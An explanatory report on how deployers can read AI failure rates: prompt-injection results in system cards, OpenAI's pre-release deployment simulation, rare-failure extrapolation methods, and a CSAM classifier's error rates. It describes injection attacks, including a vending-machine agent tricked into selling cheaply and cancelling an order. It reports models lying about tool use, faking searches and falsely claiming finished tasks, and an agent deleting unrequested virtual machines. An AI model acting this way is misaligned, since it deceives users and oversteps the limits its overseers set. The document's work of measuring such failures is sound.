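A deployer with one product is like a single test scenario. Suppose the booking company's assistant works the calendar by clicking on the screen, and one conversation in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, which makes 73 attacks a year. At the average rate of 0.54%, the owner would expect a successful attack about once every two and a half years. If her product resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded, she should expect five or six a year, and if it resembles the others, perhaps none. The average is a poor guide to either case, and she can't tell which applies to her because the card doesn't describe the scenario where attacks succeeded. An insurer covering hundreds of such companies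 could safely use the average if its customers' products resembled the test scenarios.

The figure of one conversation in 10,000 is invented, and the owner would have trouble replacing it with a real one because all of Anthropic's rates are per attack. For the browser test, Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the malicious text. This is sensible for measuring the model, but it leaves out how often an agent encounters such text in ordinary use. That rate differs between a tool that reads only the company's own files and one that opens messages from strangers.

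VentureBeat recommends that every buyer run its own injection test before launch. Clustering makes this advice more important, because only a test of the actual product can show which group it belongs to, but also harder to follow. If the product were as weak as the 13 broken coding scenarios were on average, the tester would need about 170 attempts as good as Shade's for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A non-expert deployer could hire someone to run the test, but for a small firm the price may exceed the loss it is trying to prevent.

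Limiting the damage an attack can do is more practical, because it helps in either case. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against a vending-machine agent in one of its offices, and the agent offered an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. The article advises deployers to give agents only the access a task requires and to keep human approval for payments, data exports and deletions. The owner could remove the booking assistant's ability to cancel paid appointments, and she would see the benefit without knowing her attack rate.

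### "Hijacked 31.5% of the time" and "may have solved"

The headline's "31.5% of the time" means that 31.5% of attempts succeeded when professional attackers targeted a model that was certain to read their text and had its safeguards removed. Because the phrase has no clear denominator, a reader could think that nearly a third of browsing sessions end in a hijack. The same row of the table shows that the attackers broke 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%, a more alarming figure that the headline could have used.

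The word "solved" has the opposite fault. It implies a rate of zero when the upper bound is 2.3%, and it credits the model with protection that the safeguards provided. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 is nearly as easy to attack as Opus 4.8 was, and with auto mode it also scored 0 of 129.

Both articles included the qualifications. VentureBeat explained the difference between attempts and scenarios and gave the rate with safeguards, which was then 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder wrote that the rate for Opus 5 was zero only with auto mode on and 3.7% otherwise. But a reader who remembers only the headlines will think the rate fell from 31.5% to zero in two months. If the headlines had instead compared Opus 4.8 with safeguards to Opus 5 without them, they would have shown a rise from 0.5% to 3.7%. The rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, which is a large improvement, and the rate with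 auto mode went from one success to none.

Nobody has reported what deployers did after reading either article.

### Comparing one provider with another

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, gives a single result for prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, then 3.7% succeeded, the same as the browser rate for Opus 5 without safeguards. The match is a coincidence because the companies ran different tests, but a deployer could easily conclude from it that the two models are equally safe. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested connectors, which link a model to services such as email and file storage, against attacks it already knew about. Anthropic's figure comes from professional attackers working against web pages.

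A score of this kind also makes a large change look small. The previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, scored 0.998, and the new one scored 0.963. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteenfold. OpenAI published both scores and didn't describe the change as a step backwards.

In August OpenAI added more detail for its next model family, GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic, the largest variant, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction. Indirect attacks, the kind in Anthropic's tables, arrive in outside material. They succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. TechRepublic adds that these are shares of test attempts, not the probability of a real breach. The direct rate also warrants some caution, because GPT-Red generated the attacks and OpenAI had used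 GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen the model.

Anthropic ran the same three models through the external benchmark and got the reverse of OpenAI's order. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%. A deployer choosing among these models would pick Luna based on OpenAI's figures but Sol based on Anthropic's. The small gaps in OpenAI's results may be noise. Anthropic's wider gaps are harder to dismiss, although Anthropic was testing a competitor's models.

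The external benchmark comes closest to a common measure, because several developers helped build it and one tester ran every model through the same attacks. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate against Opus 5 when attackers had 15 attempts. But Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include such safeguards. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the other models, because attackers developed the benchmark's attacks partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

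Other providers gave deployers less useful information. In VentureBeat's survey that spring, Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to injection but gave no number. Meta reported that its filters cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public set of 97 tasks, which measures the filters more than any model. Comparing one company's rates over time can also mislead. Anthropic's browser rate without safeguards was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8, but the first figure came from an automated attacker and the second from professional red-teamers (people paid to look for weaknesses by attacking).

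OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October system card, gives prompt injection its own section. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the results as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. This means that 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks succeeded, though both percentages sound excellent. The indirect rate applies to agents that read outside material.

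Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on injection, which is listed in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then Anthropic had followed Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out eight days after the Fable release. A deployer who had worked through the July tables would have had to start again within four months.

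### Does candour cost a provider customers?

Anthropic published the highest injection rates of any leading provider in spring 2026, partly because it tested harder. It used adaptive attackers, covered four settings and included results measured without safeguards. It also reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor at coding. Competitors can quote the 31.5% rate it published, while a company that publishes no rate avoids this. If deployers choose the supplier with the lowest published rate, every provider has a reason to test fewer settings, use only known attacks and report only the rate with safeguards, none of which requires a false statement.

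VentureBeat argues that the 31.5% rate is an advantage because it gives buyers a concrete figure to plan around. It advises them to treat any setting without a published rate as untested, and to ask every supplier for rates with and without safeguards and for a description of the attacker. If most buyers did this, withholding a rate would hurt a provider more than publishing a high one. The article gives advice but reports no contract won or lost because of these figures, so it doesn't support some people's claim that buyers have already rewarded Anthropic's openness.

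Providers kept publishing their results, which suggests that any penalty for doing so was bearable. Anthropic printed the same kinds of tables in July, including results on which Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5, and OpenAI went from one score in April to separate direct and indirect rates in August. However, Anthropic's rates had fallen steeply by then, which made them easier to publish. Results that got worse are stronger evidence. VentureBeat's survey includes two, the coding rate for Opus 4.8 and the connector score for GPT-5.5. Both companies published the number, but only Anthropic pointed out that it had worsened.

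VentureBeat wrote for security teams, who can send a supplier questions and judge the answers. The owner of the booking company has no such team. If one supplier publishes a rate of 31.5% and another publishes none, she may well assume that the second supplier's product is safer.

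## OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates before release

Prompt injection rates come from attacks that testers stage, so a deployer can't use them to predict how often a model will fail with ordinary customers. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating that rate before a model's release. Deployment Simulation replays real ChatGPT conversations with the new model in place of the old one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) briefly summarizes the work for general readers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the full results, including some large errors, in the research paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

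### How the replay works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

1. It takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has stripped out names and account details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
3. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then grades every reply against a written description of each known kind, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast.
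5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compares the two rates.

Replayed conversations have an advantage over invented tests because models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all of those from standard tests.

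Both the forecast and the later check depend on the grader. If it misses half of all failures, both rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. False alarms also matter when failures are this rare. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 adds 10 false failures per 100,000 replies.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, including hateful content and false claims of having finished a task. It publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and made those for earlier models after the fact.

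OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with. Both corrections made the method look worse, which is some reassurance that the team reported its results fairly.

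The table gives seven of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times too high |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times too low |
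| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3 times too low |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |

The median error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The largest error in the table was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser to do a sum while pretending to have searched for something. OpenAI forecast that this would become six times rarer, but it became three times more common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5, and they say they have since fixed the main suspected cause.

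Eleven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate, and the other nine were all too low. A deployer who reads "give or take a factor of 1.5" to mean that the actual rate is equally likely to be higher or lower than the forecast will therefore be too optimistic.

OpenAI's best-known result is that its simulation was better than a set of hard prompts at predicting whether failure rates would rise or fall from one model to the next. The hard prompts are part of OpenAI's usual tests and come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, though, and the simulation got all four right. With smaller changes included, the simulation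 was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

A simpler forecast is that each behaviour will be as frequent in the new model as in the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, where it was more accurate on eight, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be. The simulation is therefore more useful to OpenAI, as a warning that something may have gone wrong, than to a deployer who wants an estimate of the failure rate. In this test, the old model's observed rates would have given a deployer about as good an estimate.

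### What "10 in 100,000, give or take a factor of 1.5" tells a deployer

A median error of 1.5 means that about half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For a forecast of 10 in 100,000, the real rate has about an even chance of being between 6.7 and 15 in 100,000. A reader used to opinion polls may mistake this range for a 95% margin of error, which would be far wider.

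The denominator is a single reply. If the booking company's conversations contain four replies each, its 730,000 conversations a year contain 2.92 million replies, and the forecast becomes

10/100,000 × 2,920,000 = 292 failures a year

with a range of 195 to 438. Suppose that each failure is a phantom appointment costing $60. The calendar check pays for itself at about 31 failures a year, so the owner should buy it anywhere in that range. Paying someone to read every conversation starts to make sense at about 5,070 failures a year, 17 times the forecast. An error of 1.5 times changes neither decision. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would mean about 6,000 failures and would change the second.

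So the median error is not much use to her. She needs to know how often a forecast is off by more than a factor of 17, which happened in one of every 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's summary puts the median first, but she could find the one-in-20 figure only in the table in the paper's appendix.

### The floor at 1 in 200,000

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit fits the sample size for three of the four releases. Each supplied about 200,000 conversations, so the lowest rate above zero that its sample can show is one failure in 200,000 replies.

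Even at the floor, a failure with a true rate of 1 in 200,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 67,000, according to the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size).

A failure whose rate is at the floor would still happen to the booking company about 15 times a year. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, the same failure would happen 12,500 times a day.

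### Other people's conversations

The forecasts cover conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use them to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and all API traffic. The booking company connects through the API, so the sample contains no conversations from products like its own.

Of the 20 behaviours, claiming to have finished a task without doing it is the closest to a phantom appointment. GPT-5.4 did this in 259 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies, or about 1 in 390. The owner can't use that rate for her assistant. Her rate could be much higher, because her assistant does little except confirm bookings, while many ChatGPT conversations involve no task that the model could falsely claim to have finished. It could also be much lower, because her assistant does one simple job with one tool. ChatGPT's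 safeguards also affect OpenAI's figure, and her product may lack them.

Failure rates vary even within ChatGPT. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from that model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation, but the variation suggests that a forecast should state the dates of the conversations it is based on.

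### WildChat and outside testers

OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a publicly available collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. Both figures are averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the median of 1.5. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

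*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the limits in more detail, using five models. It reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, which few people asked of a chatbot in 2023. About two-thirds of the sampled chats have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a single greeting.

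This is the best available evidence on how well a forecast works when it uses one group's conversations to predict another's. The forecast is less accurate but still useful for ordinary chat, and it mostly fails for tool use, which the booking assistant depends on.

WildChat is still valuable to outsiders because an insurer or a consumer group could replay the same conversations through several providers' models and publish comparable failure rates per reply, which the injection tables in system cards don't allow. Sheahan and Carroll began this work by replaying 10,000 chats with 15 models from four developers. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge and acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using another judge reversed only five of the 105 pairs of models, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Outsiders can't check whether WildChat predicts the other companies' real failure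 rates, because that requires private data.

### Replaying a deployer's own logs

The only conversations that match a deployer's product exactly are its own. When the booking company's provider announces a new model, the owner could have a contractor replay the company's last 30,000 conversations, if her agreement with customers allows it. The contractor would cut each one off just before the assistant confirmed or refused a booking, and have the new model write that reply under the company's instructions.

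The new model needs a copy of the calendar as it stood at the time, because testing it on the live calendar would create fake appointments. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem with coding agents and used another model to simulate the tools. They gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the files and records of past tool responses. When a judge then had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Without these materials, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

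Grading is easier for the booking company than for OpenAI because a program can compare each confirmation with the copied calendar, so nobody has to read 30,000 replies. If none fails, the owner can set an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, which she couldn't do with her invented tests.

The contractor should replay the current model first. If the simulation doesn't roughly reproduce the actual number of failures, it isn't realistic enough to trust with the new model. OpenAI traced its largest errors this way. A replay also covers only one reply, so it can't show how customers would respond to a new model that asks different questions. OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating more turns made little difference for ChatGPT, but a booking depends on getting several turns right.

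### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A replay of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. For failures this rare, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the queries that come closest to failing.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the five-thousandth attempt. The researchers therefore measure each query's probability of producing the failure, rather than recording a pass or a fail. They either ask the query many times or read the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They found that the highest probability among the sampled queries tends to rise at a steady pace as they sample more.

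Q(n) is the failure probability that one in every n queries reaches or exceeds. The researchers convert Q(n) to a score, −ln(−ln Q(n)), and find that the score rises roughly linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose that the worst query in 100 fails once in 10^6 attempts and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

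| Number of queries | Exponent | How often the worst query fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Someone who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure among all the queries, which is closer to what a deployer wants to know.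 With 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These results assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones, and the researchers didn't study what happens when the mixes differ. Even with the same mix, a small test can miss a rare kind of query by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a later version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. They show that the extrapolation usually overestimates the failure rate, which is the safer error, but can greatly underestimate it when the test lacks a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures.

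In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a particularly effective type of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of these attacks 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one 94% of the time. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the attacks. The problem also appeared with real users' messages, in WildChat prompts marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a reply to these prompts would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

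The booking company could have the same problem without any attackers. Suppose one customer in 5,000 mixes two languages in a message and the assistant handles this badly. A test of 1,000 conversations would have an 82% chance of including no such customer, but a year of business would bring 146 of them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its worst failures follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold in a small language model. A deployer that can't retrain the model can still deliberately collect unusual cases for its tests.

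### Making rare failures common enough to count

Several methods from 2026 estimate rare failures by producing them more often than they would naturally occur and then correcting for it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal signals to make a less safe copy. They count the copy's harmful answers, giving each answer less weight the more likely the copy was to write it compared with the original. If the copy was 1,000 times more likely to write a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than if they had simply counted the original model's failures.

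They also showed that testing a model with a single attempt per request can miss most of the requests it would answer harmfully if asked many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they tried each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate rare failure rates using two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. They reverse the effect of the training, going past the earlier version, until failures are common. They measure the failure rate at that point and how steeply it is changing, then extrapolate back to the model they care about. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The method estimated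 rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 graded answers, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

Liu and colleagues leave the model as it is. They have it write many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem headed for failure and drop some of the harmless ones. Each copy carries only a share of the original's weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimated failure rate.

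These three methods give a failure rate per answer to a particular prompt, so a deployer still needs to know how often its customers send such prompts. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. The methods require access to the model's inner workings, so a deployer that uses the model through an API has to rely on the provider to run them.

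The choice of method can depend on which mistake is worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion on very small models. Their own method often did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. A provider that publishes such a rate should therefore say whether its method usually overestimates or underestimates. An insurer would rather have an estimate that is too high, but a deployer deciding whether to pay for human review might not.

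### Do system cards print the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues suggest publishing forecasts and outcomes in system cards. OpenAI's cards have since drawn on simulations, but the reported results are hard for a deployer to use. The GPT-5.6 card describes incidents from a simulation of OpenAI staff's work. In one, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user wanted deleted, so it picked three others without asking. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the Astra card covers a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

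An anecdote illustrates what can go wrong, and a ratio shows which model did better, but a deployer cannot multiply either by its own usage to estimate how many failures to expect. Both also come from OpenAI employees' use of coding agents, which is even less like a booking assistant's work than ChatGPT conversations are. The research paper has a table pairing forecasts with outcomes, which a deployer could use to judge how far to trust the next forecast.

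### Labelling the three kinds of rate

A provider can now arrive at a failure rate of "1 in 100,000" by counting failures, simulating a release or extrapolating from a smaller test. The number looks the same in each case, so the provider has to state which method it used.

| Kind of rate | What it rests on | What should accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | Failures that someone observed in tests or real use | The number of failures and of occasions, the upper bound, and how the provider looked for failures |
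| Simulated | Old conversations replayed with a new model | Whose conversations and from when, which safeguards were on, the floor, and past forecasts beside their outcomes, with the worst miss |
| Extrapolated | A trend extended beyond the test, or back from an altered model | The size of the test, how far the trend goes beyond it, the usual size and direction of the error, and which kinds of input were missing |

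A single sentence would be more useful to a non-expert deployer than a technical appendix. A counted rate could be reported as "7 failures in 700,000 ChatGPT replies in March", a simulated rate as "2 failures in 200,000 replayed ChatGPT conversations; one earlier forecast was 21 times too low", and an extrapolated rate as "no failures in 1,000 tests; the trend suggests 1 in 100,000, but could be wrong by ten times or more". The owner of the booking company might plan her budget around the counted rate, but the extrapolated rate would be too uncertain to justify cancelling her insurance.

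A simulated rate should also have an expiry date. OpenAI's check on GPT-5.4 used conversations from the second and third weeks after release, so within a month of release a provider can replace the forecast with a rate counted from actual conversations.

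## A child-safety classifier and its error rates

Each rate in the previous cases measures one kind of failure. A classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, can fail in two ways. It can miss material it should flag or flag material it should leave alone. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so a deployer needs to know both rates.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Approved organisations can use the classifier for free. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card published for a CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and connected the classifier to its review tool, Coop, at launch, so it has an interest in the classifier's success.

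### What the card covers

The classifier is meant to find abusive images that nobody has catalogued yet. Platforms catch known images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of verified material. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so the classifier scores it on its visual features. A separate signal indicates whether the image may be AI-generated. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), OpenAI cautions that a score alone can't establish abuse and that people with expertise must review the image. OpenAI also makes human review a condition of access. ROOST explains that an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that collects such reports.

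In the card, OpenAI defines its categories and describes how it trained and tested the classifier on NCMEC's data from past cases. It reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and by the child's age, race and sex. The limits it discloses include weaker performance on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and it hasn't tested the classifier on video.

The card also covers the trade-off between precision and recall. *Recall* is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are abusive. Both depend on the *threshold*, the score above which the classifier flags an image. Raising the threshold lowers recall and usually improves precision.

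This is much more than OpenAI offered for its general moderation model in June. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one score per category, such as 0.872 for sexual text about minors. Each score summarises precision across every level of recall. A deployer can't use it to work out how many posts its staff would have to read, because it isn't tied to any threshold.

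### Ten million images

Precision also depends on the base rate, which differs from one service to another. For example, a hypothetical photo-sharing service receives 10 million images a month, of which 1 in 100,000 is abusive. Its classifier detects 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. Each month it finds 90 of the 100 abusive images and misses 10, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent images, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images is abusive.

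In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of innocent images flagged,

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

On a test set in which half the images are abusive, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. A deployer who took that figure from a card and expected one false alarm per thousand flags would have far too few reviewers. OpenAI's card has a section on this subject, which ROOST says explains why precision on a test set can look very different on real traffic, but OpenAI can't supply the base rate for somebody else's service.

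The table changes one thing at a time and assumes that a reviewer spends a minute on each flag. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| Higher threshold (70% detected, 0.01% of innocent images flagged) | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 18 |
| Lower threshold (97% detected, 1% of innocent images flagged) | 97 | 3 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,668 |
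| Original threshold, 1 image in 1,000 abusive | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 47% | 317 |
| Original threshold, 1 image in a million abusive | 9 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 167 |

The original example needs about one full-time reviewer. The higher threshold needs a reviewer for a little over two days a month, and the lower one needs more than ten people. Moving from the higher threshold to the original finds 20 more abusive images, with about 450 extra reviews for each. Moving from the original to the lower threshold finds seven more, with nearly 13,000 extra reviews for each. The booking company could compare the price of a check with the price of a refund, but nobody can put a price on missing an image of a child who may still be in danger. The service can at least compare how many more images its reviewers would find at each threshold with the time they would need.

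A higher base rate increases reviewers' exposure to abusive images more than it increases their hours. When 1 image in 1,000 is abusive, review takes about twice as long as in the original example, but staff see 9,000 abusive images a month instead of 90. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers recommends training and a well-being programme for reviewers, and tools that limit their exposure to harmful material. A service that budgeted only for reviewers' hours would underestimate the cost of protecting them.

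The base rate can also change when the users stay the same. If hash matching runs first and removes the known images, fewer abusive images reach the classifier and its precision falls, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

Real base rates are hard to find. Thorn's *2025 Impact*, a report from a nonprofit that sells detection tools, gives 5.3 million suspected CSAM files among the 415.3 billion its customers processed, or about 1 in 78,000. That is close to the invented base rate, but the count of suspected files may include false alarms and omit files the tools missed. If the tools flagged only those 5.3 million files, the invented false-alarm rate of 0.1% is far too high, since it would have produced about 415 million false alarms.

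### What a deployer can measure for itself

A service can estimate its own false-alarm rate fairly easily. In the original example, a trial on 100,000 typical images would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the monthly workload to within about 20%. The trial has to use the service's own images, because a service where parents store holiday photographs has far more innocent pictures of children than a site that sells used cars.

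Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed images never reach a reviewer. In the example, ten abusive images remain among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so someone checking at random would look at about a million images for each abusive one found. The service therefore has to take its recall from the card, and can then use it to estimate its base rate. If reviewers confirm 90 abusive images in a month and recall is 90%, the service probably received about 100.

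### The results OpenAI announced

Press coverage of the launch focused on a different figure. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows almost directly from the first. If the classifier finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

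A deployer can't work out the precision from either figure. It could have risen from 0.9% to 1.7%, or from 40% to 77%. Both figures also compare the classifier with OpenAI's own earlier tool, so they don't help a service that now uses Google's or Thorn's. AiSeek adds that the images came from ChatGPT uploads and that results may differ elsewhere.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that look comparable but aren't:

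- Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI image and video models, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision at a high threshold on fal's own traffic.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall for one kind of material.

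A deployer can't assume that fal's 72% precision will hold on its own service, because precision depends on how common abusive images are. Fewer than 1% of the images that the invented classifier flags on the photo-sharing service are abusive, but the same classifier would reach 72% precision on a service where about 1 image in 350 was abusive. The 72% probably reflects some combination of a strict threshold, a high base rate and a good classifier.

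### 61.3% for one group

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. The 61.3% figure may be the most important number in the card, but OpenAI left it out of its headline claims. The classifier missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black and between 10% and 16% of the others, so an image tagged as Black was 2.5 to 4 times as likely to be missed.

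Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even if the test set had held only 30 abusive images tagged as Black, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, which still leaves the rate below 84.5%. The meaning of the gap outside the test set is less certain. Rodriguez and colleagues say that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set is representative. They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what a classifier works from. A service in Brazil or India would struggle to match its users to those categories.

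An average can hide the gap almost completely. Suppose that 10% of the abusive images in a test set are tagged as Black and that the classifier detects 88% of the rest. Overall recall is

0.10 × 61.3% + 0.90 × 88% ≈ 85%

which looks perfectly healthy. On a service where 60% of the abusive images show Black children, the same calculation gives 72%. Out of 1,000 abusive images the first service would miss about 147 and the second about 280, with the same classifier at the same threshold.

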